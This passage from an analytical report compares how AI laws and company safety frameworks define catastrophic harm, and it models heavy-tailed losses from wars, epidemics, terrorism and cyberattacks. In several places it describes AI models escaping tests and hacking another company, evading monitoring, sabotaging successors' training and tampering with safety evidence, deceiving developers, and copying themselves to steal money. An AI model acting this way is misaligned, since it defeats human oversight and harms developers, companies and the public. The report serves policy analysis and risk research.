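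Other definitions determine who has to comply. A frontier model is one whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and the strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, which capabilities the developer thinks could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature let the companies choose those capability thresholds.

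New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definition as California's law. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has California's floor, its three kinds of conduct and its "single incident" condition. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 had set the floor at 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York probably lowered it to 50 more to make state rules match than because of any new analysis of catastrophes.

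The two laws differ more in their reporting deadlines and fines. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, while New York can fine one up to $3 million for violations after the first. The fines are for breaking the rules on publishing, reporting and following a safety plan, and are separate from any liability for the harm itself.

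California's rules may soon change. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Its own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor's office, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

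The minimum harm that counts as catastrophic could easily stay the same. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review some definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. New York's regulator, by contrast, can recommend updates to any part of the state's act in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

Members of Congress have proposed several laws on frontier AI, but none had passed by early December 2026. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which Politico obtained in October. It uses the same threshold for a much stronger power, blocking a model. The government could do this only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

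### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. These risks are specific to those models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through the products and services that use the models. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in euros for a risk to qualify. The European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way for developers to comply with the Act.

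Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. To decide whether a risk is systemic, they consider features such as how fast the harm would develop, whether it would set off further harms, whether a few people could cause a very large effect, and whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

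Irreversibility therefore helps a risk to qualify as systemic. Once it has qualified, the Code has no higher grade for harms that are permanent.

For each systemic risk, the Code's signatories define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier above the model's current level. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. Unlike the two state laws, the Code also calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm. These can take the form of a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers, so a developer can comply using the kind of risk matrix that Cox criticised.

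The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on what has happened. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. This is a rough severity scale, and permanence puts an event near the top of it. But it applies only after the harm has occurred, and only if someone is able to report it.

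### OpenAI's two floors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most serious risks, sets two floors for severe harm, either "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the "hundreds of billions of dollars". The company says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI tracks a type of risk closely only if it meets four other tests. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, a way to measure the relevant capability, and something new about the outcome compared with what people could do with older tools. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

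OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It sets the minimum for catastrophic harm at 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. It does not mention serious injuries, but the omission is probably loose wording, because the document also refers to catastrophic risks as California law defines them.

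The dollar figure in the first policy is at least 200 times the one in the second. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe for OpenAI's legal compliance but fall below the bar for severe harm in its own policy.

The newer framework sorts loss of control into three tiers:

| Tier | Ability to do tasks | Ability to avoid oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on complex tasks, but well below human experts | Deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
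| 2 | About as good as a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection in many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Better than the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

These tiers describe the model but not what would happen if people lost control of it. A tier 3 model might escape, cause a few billion dollars of damage and then run out of computing power, or it might take over permanently. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, but it does so with tiers like these, which use capability as a proxy for severity. OpenAI also describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

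### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has chosen not to set a general numerical threshold for catastrophe. According to a footnote in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning and refers to the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Separate company documents address the numerical thresholds in laws such as SB 53.

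The policy does give a point of comparison for one threat: new kinds of chemical and biological weapons count if they could cause events "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The pandemic caused about seven million reported deaths, around 140,000 times California's minimum. This is still only a minimum, so a pandemic a hundred times worse would also meet the description.

Anthropic uses a different kind of definition for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. It covers sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model inside an AI company might manipulate how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

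This wording is useful for unbounded harms because an assessor can look for a lasting rise in the probability of catastrophe without waiting for deaths or putting a value on the final outcome. But "substantially" has no number attached, so one assessor might count a rise of 0.1 percentage points while another might require 10. The wording also covers only sabotage by AI systems, so it wouldn't apply if people gradually handed over control because the systems worked well.

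Anthropic is much more precise about capabilities. One of its thresholds for automated AI research is AI progress at double the expected rate. According to a footnote, if a normal year brings a 9-fold gain from extra computing power and better algorithms, double the rate means roughly an 81-fold gain. Anthropic gives no comparable example for "global catastrophe".

Anthropic also publishes regular assessments under the policy. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It states its main claims in words rather than numbers, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that catastrophic harm of certain kinds is "likely to be mitigated". Readers cannot check a claim that expected harm is low without knowing what the assessors assumed about the worst case.

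The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also describes severe harm without a count of deaths or dollars. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. A model reaches the level for loss of control when it understands its situation and can hide its actions well enough that the company cannot rule out that it will seriously undermine human control.

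### A floor for harms and tiers for capabilities

These documents use different numbers but have much the same structure. They describe the harm that makes a risk serious enough to cover, then use capability thresholds to determine which safeguards a model needs.

| Rule or policy | Smallest harm that counts | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Yes |
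| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No general number; for new weapons, comparable to COVID-19 | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | No number | No |

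The structure began with the companies. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that such company frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic has since loosened its policy. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide part on its own.

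Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can help someone with basic technical training create a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological weapon, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The policy associates the Critical threshold with possible deaths in the millions, so in this case the tiers partly follow severity.

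But they follow it only loosely. Jackson and colleagues' objection to capability thresholds also applies here, and there is no further tier for harm from which humanity could never recover.

The state laws are cruder. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills eight billion meet the same definition and have the same reporting deadline, and a developer that hid either risk would face the same maximum fine. None of the duties in California's law depends on the scale of the risk, although the legislature wrote in its statement of intentions that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

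### Gradual harm and the "single incident"

The single-incident condition probably has a sensible purpose, which is to keep unrelated losses from being added together. A popular model might play some part in thousands of frauds and accidents, and if their total counted, every large developer might permanently be above the floor.

A per-incident loss floor works well for an explosion or a cyberattack but less well for a loss of control that develops slowly, partly because neither state law defines "incident". Suppose an AI agent escapes, copies itself to rented servers and steals $5 million from each of 300 companies over two years, for a total of $1.5 billion. The total exceeds the floor if the escape is the incident, but each theft falls far below it if the thefts are separate incidents. A court could reasonably decide either way.

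Both laws can cover a slow process that might end in a sudden disaster, because they include harms that have yet to happen. For example, a model that secretly weakened its successor's safety training could create a catastrophic risk even though it would hurt nobody at the time. The developer would have to foresee that the sabotage could lead to a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or enough property damage to qualify.

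Passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI, is much harder to fit into the definition. It could fail every part, because no model evades control, no incident can be dated, and there may be no early deaths or damage. Yet the findings at the start of SB 53 list loss of control among the catastrophic risks that concerned the legislature.

Both laws have a partial remedy. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and some of these are far below the harm floor:

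- If a loss of control causes any death or bodily injury, the developer has to report it, so one injured person is enough.
- If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the developer may have to report it even though nobody has been hurt. This applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

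The rule on deception is the more useful of the two for unbounded harms because it could reveal a problem while people can still correct it. But it depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only harm from a single incident. A model could escape from a test and break into another company's systems. Under SB 53 as enacted, the developer might not have to report this if the model injured no one, caused less than $1 billion of damage and did not deceive the developer in the way the rule describes.

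The documents without a single-incident condition cover slow harms better, at least in their wording. The EU's definition of loss of control, for example, doesn't depend on any particular incident. OpenAI's "irremediable" test could cover a gradual process that nobody can reverse, although the capability behind it might not meet the company's requirement that it be measurable. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement closely but puts a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown in a separate group of capabilities that need more research.

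### Why legislators like floors

Floors have practical advantages. Officials and courts can count deaths and add up damage, but they would struggle to decide whether a harm was "existential". A company can tell in advance roughly what kinds of event the law covers. Because a floor sets no upper limit, it includes extinction without anyone having to predict how bad the worst case could be.

Setting a floor also avoids most of the problem of valuing harms. California's two figures imply that, at the floor, one death or serious injury is equivalent to $20 million of property damage, but the legislature didn't have to apply that rate to larger harms or decide how to count future generations.

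These advantages are strongest when every risk above the floor calls for the same response. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, which is reasonable whether a model threatens 60 people or everyone. The same argument supports keeping Category 5 as the top level for hurricanes.

The case for a floor is weaker when officials use it to decide whether to block a model, as they would under Anthropic's draft bill, because that decision also depends on how likely the harm is, and a floor only deals with severity. The state laws require a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but don't give a number for either word. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 60 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. The expected harm is 0.6 deaths for the first and about 8,000 for the second, even if we count only people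 alive today. An official who took "material" to mean "reasonably likely" would act only on the first.

### How much risk companies accept

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most serious and widespread gaps was that companies generally failed to set a quantitative risk tolerance, also called a risk threshold.

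The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the gap remains in the new documents. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", and it decides this through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that, for example, AI systems will not carry out irreversible sabotage. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy history page that its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the policy doesn't set a maximum probability for any size of harm.

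When a company decides whether to release a model, it accepts some level of risk without saying what it is. It has a fair reason not to give a number. If it announced a limit of, say, one in 100,000 a year for a disaster with a million deaths, it would have no reliable way to show that it had met the limit, and a false number could do more damage than an honest verbal judgement. A single limit at the harm floor wouldn't be enough either, because two models could have the same chance of causing at least 50 deaths and very different chances of causing a million. A useful tolerance has to account for how quickly the probability falls as the losses grow.

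## How heavy-tailed losses are modelled

Statisticians use an exceedance curve to show how quickly the probability of exceeding a given loss falls as the loss grows. Kaplan and Garrick preferred this kind of graph to a single average. The tail is the part of the curve that covers the largest losses. Two curves can look alike for ordinary disasters and still imply very different chances of an extreme one.

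### The Pareto law

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto law. If $m$ is the smallest loss the model covers, the probability that a loss $X$ exceeds some size $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad x \ge m$$

The tail index $\alpha$ controls how fast the exceedance curve falls. Each tenfold increase in size divides the probability by $10^{\alpha}$, which is about 32 when $\alpha$ is 1.5, 10 when it is 1, and about 3 when it is 0.5. The divisor is the same at every size, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

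An exponential tail falls in a different way:

$$P(X > x) = e^{-(x-m)/s}$$

In the exponential model, every additional $s$ deaths divides the probability by about 2.7. The table compares the two models for disasters that kill at least 1,000 people. Both average 3,000 deaths ($\alpha = 1.5$ for the Pareto law, $s = 2{,}000$ for the exponential).

| Deaths above | Exponential tail | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
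| 10,000 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 32 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3 × 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10²¹⁷ | 1 in 32,000 |

An analyst who wrongly chose the exponential model would rule out a million deaths altogether.

To find the average of the Pareto law, add $m$ to the area under the exceedance curve above $m$:

$$E[X] = m + \int_m^{\infty} \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha} dx = m + \frac{m}{\alpha - 1} = \frac{\alpha m}{\alpha - 1}$$

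This works only if $\alpha$ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the area up to a size $x$ is $m \ln(x/m)$, which grows without limit as $x$ grows, and below 1 the area grows faster, so the average is infinite in both cases.

The value of $\alpha$ determines how much each tenfold range of losses, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths or 10,000 to 100,000, adds to the average. When $\alpha$ is 1, every range adds the same amount, like the losses of 1, 2, 4 and 8 described earlier. When $\alpha$ is 1.5, each range adds about a third as much as the one below it, so the total approaches a finite limit. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, each range adds about three times as much as the one below it, so the largest possible losses make up most of the average.

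### When the ceiling determines the average

Now put a ceiling $H$ on the losses, so that anything larger counts as $H$. The area stops at $H$, and the average is finite for every $\alpha$:

$$E = m + \frac{m}{\alpha - 1}\left[1 - \left(\frac{m}{H}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right] \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad E = m\left(1 + \ln\frac{H}{m}\right) \quad (\alpha = 1)$$

With a minimum of 1,000 deaths, the averages are:

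| Tail index | Ceiling of 8 billion | Ceiling of 80 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,999 | 2,993 |
| 1 | 16,900 | 12,300 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 million | 565,000 |

Lowering the ceiling $H$ on losses a hundredfold hardly changes the average loss when the tail index $\alpha$ is 1.5, but cuts it tenfold when $\alpha$ is 0.5. When $\alpha$ is below 1 and the ceiling is high, the average loss grows roughly in proportion to $H^{1-\alpha}$.

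The lack of an agreed maximum matters little when the tail index is well above 1, because two people whose ceilings differ by a factor of 100 can still agree on the expected harm. If the index is 0.5, half of the expected harm of 5.7 million comes from the 1-in-2,800 chance of reaching the ceiling, and the choice of ceiling largely determines the estimate.

Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that models with an infinite average often fit the data better, even though the world contains a finite number of people and a finite amount of money. They also argue that adding a ceiling or a lighter tail can give "varying or even misleading results". *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can ever be sure a real data set came from an infinite-mean model.

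### Why past averages mislead

With a heavy enough tail, most historical records lack the events that contribute most to the average. In the model with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, for example, the worst disaster kills fewer than about 21 million people in half of all records of 100 disasters. The average in those records is typically around 145,000 deaths, about a fortieth of the true figure. It is too low even when the data are collected correctly, because the record is too short to reliably include the largest disasters.

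Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates the problem by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would see long runs of tiny people and, very occasionally, a giant who changed the average completely.

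The previous record is also a poor guide to the next one. Under a Pareto law with $\alpha = 1.5$, losses that exceed a given size average three times that size, however large it is. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, contrasts such losses with measurements whose records rise slowly. Hurricane Patricia in 2015 broke the record for low central pressure, a measure of a storm's intensity, by only 1.1%. The gaps in hurricane damage are larger, with the second most damaging storm since 1980 costing 44% more than the third.

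This affects the argument over whether the world has become more peaceful since 1945. Clauset counted five large interstate wars that began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939. He found that a model in which nothing had changed would produce a calm spell at least as marked 62% of the time. The calm would have to last about another century before statisticians could distinguish it from luck. He concludes that the record is too short to show whether efforts to prevent war have worked.

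### Estimating the tail index

Since the average is so unstable, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends working from the tail index, which researchers can estimate with less noise. The Hill estimator does this using only the $k$ largest losses, ordered from $X_1$, the largest, to $X_k$:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln\frac{X_j}{X_k}\right]^{-1}$$

The Hill estimator measures how far the $k$ largest losses spread out above the smallest of them. It divides each loss by that smallest one, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal as the estimated tail index, so an average of 2 gives an index of 0.5. Choosing $k$ is difficult because including too many events lets ordinary losses distort the estimate, while including too few makes it noisy. Researchers usually plot the estimate against $k$ and look for a flat stretch, but Chen and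 Wang note that some data sets don't have one.

Another method, called peaks over threshold, keeps only the losses above some level $u$ and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it:

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. If $\xi$ is positive, the far tail follows a power law with $\alpha = 1/\xi$. If $\xi$ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if it is negative, the losses have a maximum. The method is based on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan that, for a large class of distributions, the distribution of the excesses approaches this form as the threshold rises. Researchers can therefore study the tail without modelling the losses below the threshold.

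Modellers usually fit the curve by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of $\xi$ and $\beta$ that make the observed losses most probable. With $k$ losses above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. History's large epidemics give roughly 25 events and a $\xi$ of 1.6, so the standard error is 0.52 and the 95% range for $\alpha$ is about 0.4 to 1.7. In the example with a ceiling of 8 billion, the low end of that range gives an average of 23 million deaths and the high end gives 2,400. Halving the standard error would take four times as many large disasters. Uncertainty about the parameters can itself make a tail heavier, an effect central to Martin Weitzman's argument about climate change.

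### Wars

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) compiled 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 with more than 25,000 deaths and estimated $\xi$ at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. That gives a tail index of about 0.67, clearly below 1.

Many of the death tolls are little better than guesses. Historians often put the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million deaths, but the true figure could be a tenth of that. To account for this uncertainty, Cirillo and Taleb repeatedly redrew each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, and the tail index hardly changed. Deciding what counts as one war is harder. The "Mongolian Invasions", for example, group together campaigns spread over two centuries. A court applying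 California's law might similarly have to decide whether hundreds of thefts by one AI agent are a single incident.

Clauset used a narrower and cleaner record, the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law fits well for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. He reports an exponent of 1.53 for the probability density, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.53. If the pattern holds, there is a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War over a century.

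A later study, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), offers an explanation for the heavy tail. It compared battle deaths from year to year within conflicts between 1946 and 2008. In many years the recorded intensity of the fighting did not change. When it did, it could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold in a year, and falls of the same size were about as likely. A few rises in a row multiply together, so a small war can become an enormous one. The study also found that large civil wars tend to calm down, while wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation. This matches the historical record, in which very large civil wars are rarer than very large wars between states.

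### Epidemics

There is less evidence for epidemics, and it is more sharply disputed. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) listed 72 epidemics from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million, and the Black Death accounts for almost 40% of the deaths. Using the 25 epidemics above a threshold of about 200,000 deaths, they estimated $\xi$ at 1.62, or a tail index of 0.62. They acknowledge that, with a standard error of 0.52, the average could be finite, but other plots of the data led them to favour an infinite one. Covid-19 was below the threshold because it had killed about 133,500 people when they compiled the list.

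Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fitted them just as well. In a log-normal, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The tail is still heavy, but it eventually falls faster than any power law, so the average is finite. Corral could not reject a power law for the 21 largest epidemics, but when he included smaller ones, the log-normal fitted significantly better. The estimated tail index also kept rising as he raised the threshold, as it would for a log-normal.

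Corral's criticism is statistically convincing, but it makes less practical difference than one might expect, because even a finite average can depend heavily on the ceiling. His fitted log-normal has an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of that comes from hypothetical epidemics with death tolls larger than the world population. With a ceiling at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion, the average drops to about 14 million, which is still almost three times the historical average.

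In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues avoided the population ceiling by measuring deaths per year as a share of the world's population, a rate with no fixed maximum because an epidemic can last much less than a year. They assembled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with usable death counts, and found a tail index of 0.71. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu now occurs about once in 400 years. Their measure is useful for planning hospital capacity, but it doesn't give total deaths, so estimating expected harm still requires accounting for the ceiling.

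### Terrorism and cyber losses

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) analysed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the tail index was about 1.4. Because this is above 1, the average death toll is finite even without a ceiling.

"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" examined whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a fluke, since the 2,749 deaths in New York were more than five times the toll of the next largest attack. The study removed 9/11 from the data, resampled the remaining attacks 10,000 times, fitted a curve to the tail of each sample and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large over the 40 years. A power law put the chance at 30%, or 35% when the threshold for the start of the tail could vary.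 A stretched exponential, another heavy-tailed curve, gave 19%, and a log-normal gave 11%. Statistical tests did not show which of the three curves fitted best. Even with thousands of attacks on record, the estimate varied threefold with the choice of curve, although every version implied that 9/11 was not a fluke.

These estimates assume that the process behind the attacks stays the same. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) instead uses a model that lets extremes change over time, and applies it to daily terrorism deaths from 1968 to 2009, a period that includes the surge during the insurgency in Iraq. Tracking a changing tail takes even more data than estimating a fixed one. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) follows a fitted exponent through two wars and warns that the exponent's apparent ups and downs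 could come from a few large events or a shift in the threshold.

Researchers disagree about whether cyber losses have a finite average. Chen and Wang list earlier estimates of the tail index between 0.6 and 0.7, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found values below 1 across business sectors, using losses from 2008 to 2020. A tail index below 1 implies an infinite average. However, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found a finite average in complaints that victims made to the authorities. These complaints probably cover a different population of losses, with many small frauds and few of the large corporate losses that concern insurers.

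In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) tested whether small events can help predict large ones. They began with 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, each costing at least $1 billion, and used a language model to extract smaller events, the "kittens", from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They estimated the cost of each event from the number of victims. The smaller events were consistent with the same power law as the catastrophes, in which the probability of an event exceeding a given size falls five- to sevenfold for each tenfold increase in size (a tail index between 0.70 and 0.85).

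Extending the line, they expect an event 100 times as large as the worst of 2020–2024 about once every 206 years, costing $100 billion to $250 billion. The $125 billion that Conte and Kelly give for Hurricane Harvey falls in the lower half of that range. The estimate is a bold extrapolation from five years of claims, but other researchers can check it as more claims come in.

| Losses | Source | Events used | Tail index |
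|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, years 1–2015 | Cirillo and Taleb | 331 of 565 | 0.67 |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Clauset | 51 of 95 | 0.53 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | Cirillo and Taleb | 25 of 72 | 0.62 |
| Epidemic intensity, 1600–1945 | Marani and colleagues | 182 with death counts | 0.71 |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | Clauset and Woodard | Those with 10 or more deaths, of 13,274 | 1.4 |
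| Cyber events | Henderson and colleagues | 24 catastrophes and smaller claims | 0.70–0.85 |

Some kinds of disaster have a tail index above 1. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) estimates $\xi$ at 0.49 for deaths from climate hazards, with a range of 0.17 to 0.91. This estimate gives a tail index of about 2, and the average is finite across the whole range.

### Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean

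No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true average for wars must be finite even though the fitted tail index is below 1. The average of past wars is a poor estimate of it. Cirillo and Taleb's war study estimates it in five steps:

1. Rescale each death toll to the world population of 2015, so that a war that killed 1% of humanity in the year 800 counts as 72 million deaths. Call the result $Y$. The ceiling $H$ is 7.2 billion, and the analysis covers wars above a threshold $L$ of 145,000.
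2. Stretch the scale so that the ceiling moves to infinity:

$$Z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - L}\right)$$

3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the $Z$ values. They have no ceiling, so an unbounded tail is a legitimate model for them. The estimate of $\xi$ is 1.59, which gives a tail index of 0.63.
4. Convert the fitted curve back to deaths, which puts every loss below $H$:

$$Y = H - (H - L)\,e^{(L - Z)/H}$$

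5. Calculate the average of the converted curve. With $\sigma$ as the fitted scale, $c = \alpha\sigma/H$ and $\Gamma$ the upper incomplete gamma function, it is

$$E[Y] = L + (H - L)\,c^{\alpha}\,e^{c}\,\Gamma(1 - \alpha, c)$$

The stretching in step 2 barely changes moderate losses. A war with 73 million deaths moves to 73.4 million. The largest conflict in the data, China's Three Kingdoms period, which killed about 19% of the world's population, moves only from 1.35 billion to 1.5 billion. A war with 7.1 billion deaths, however, moves to about 31 billion. The transformation therefore mainly affects the part of the curve beyond the recorded wars, where it bends the tail down to meet the ceiling.

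Cirillo and Taleb call the result a "shadow" mean because it isn't visible in the data. For wars above the threshold, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, while the simple average is 17.7 million. The precise figure deserves little weight, because putting their published parameters into the formula gives closer to 30 million, and the ratio of the two averages ranges from 1.85 to 2.88 depending on the threshold. In their epidemic study, the same method gives a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, against a simple average of 13.9 million.

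The method is a clear improvement on both an infinite average and the simple average. Its weakness is that it assumes the tail fitted to past wars continues, apart from the bend, up to a war that kills everyone, which no data can test. Cirillo and Taleb themselves point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected Australia, whereas a modern war could reach everywhere. This is a reason to doubt that ancient and modern wars belong on one curve. Clauset objects to rescaling by population because it implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. His objection matters more for the number of deaths than for the tail index, which is similar with and without rescaling.

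Cirillo and Taleb also tried a ceiling of 9 billion, which is 25% higher, and the shadow mean rose by about 9%, to 40.4 million. This is reassuring for deaths among living people, since a ceiling of 9 trillion would be implausible. But someone might argue for a ceiling that high if the harm included people who would otherwise have lived in the future. With the same tail index, a ceiling a million times higher would raise the shadow mean roughly 170-fold.

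### Whether these data apply to AI

These records are most relevant where AI would contribute to a familiar kind of disaster. An insurer worried about AI-assisted hacking could reasonably start from Henderson and colleagues' curve, then ask whether AI makes attacks more frequent or changes how large they get. More frequent attacks would be serious even if the tail stayed the same. In Clauset and Woodard's power-law forecast for 2012 to 2021, the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 rose from 46% with 2,000 deadly terrorist attacks a year to 94% with 10,000.

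Past epidemics are a less reliable guide to AI-assisted biological weapons. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and all those after 1945, so that their curve would describe diseases spreading without modern medicine. Modern medicine would be available after a deliberate release, but the attackers might have designed the pathogen to resist it. The historical tail index could therefore be too high or too low for such an attack.

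For loss of control, the gap is much wider. Extrapolating from small events to large ones works only if similar processes produce both. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, argue that the smooth distribution of attack sizes makes this plausible for terrorism. Nobody has shown anything similar for AI. Fitting a tail to recorded AI incidents, such as the deleted company database, and extending it to a permanent takeover would assume that similar processes cause both. A system that can resist correction may cause harm in ways that weaker systems never do, in which case even thousands of small incidents would contain little information about the largest ones.

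The research on escalation gives some reason to expect a heavy tail in AI losses. Wars become huge because their growth compounds, and AI failures could compound too if a system copies itself or many companies depend on the same faulty model. This argument from mechanism doesn't supply a tail index, and it doesn't solve the earlier problem that a loss of control may have no measurable size.

An analyst who borrows a tail index from wars or epidemics is therefore judging how similar AI disasters would be to those events, and should report results for several values of the index. In the earlier example, lowering the index from 1.5 to 0.5 while keeping the ceiling at 8 billion raises expected deaths nearly 1,900-fold.

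## How AI risk models treat extreme losses

Researchers have no past AI disasters from which to estimate how likely extreme losses are, so they mostly break the risk into parts. They ask who might cause the harm, which steps would have to succeed and how much damage would follow, and then combine the answers. The result depends heavily on how they handle rare cases of enormous damage.

### From attackers to annual damage

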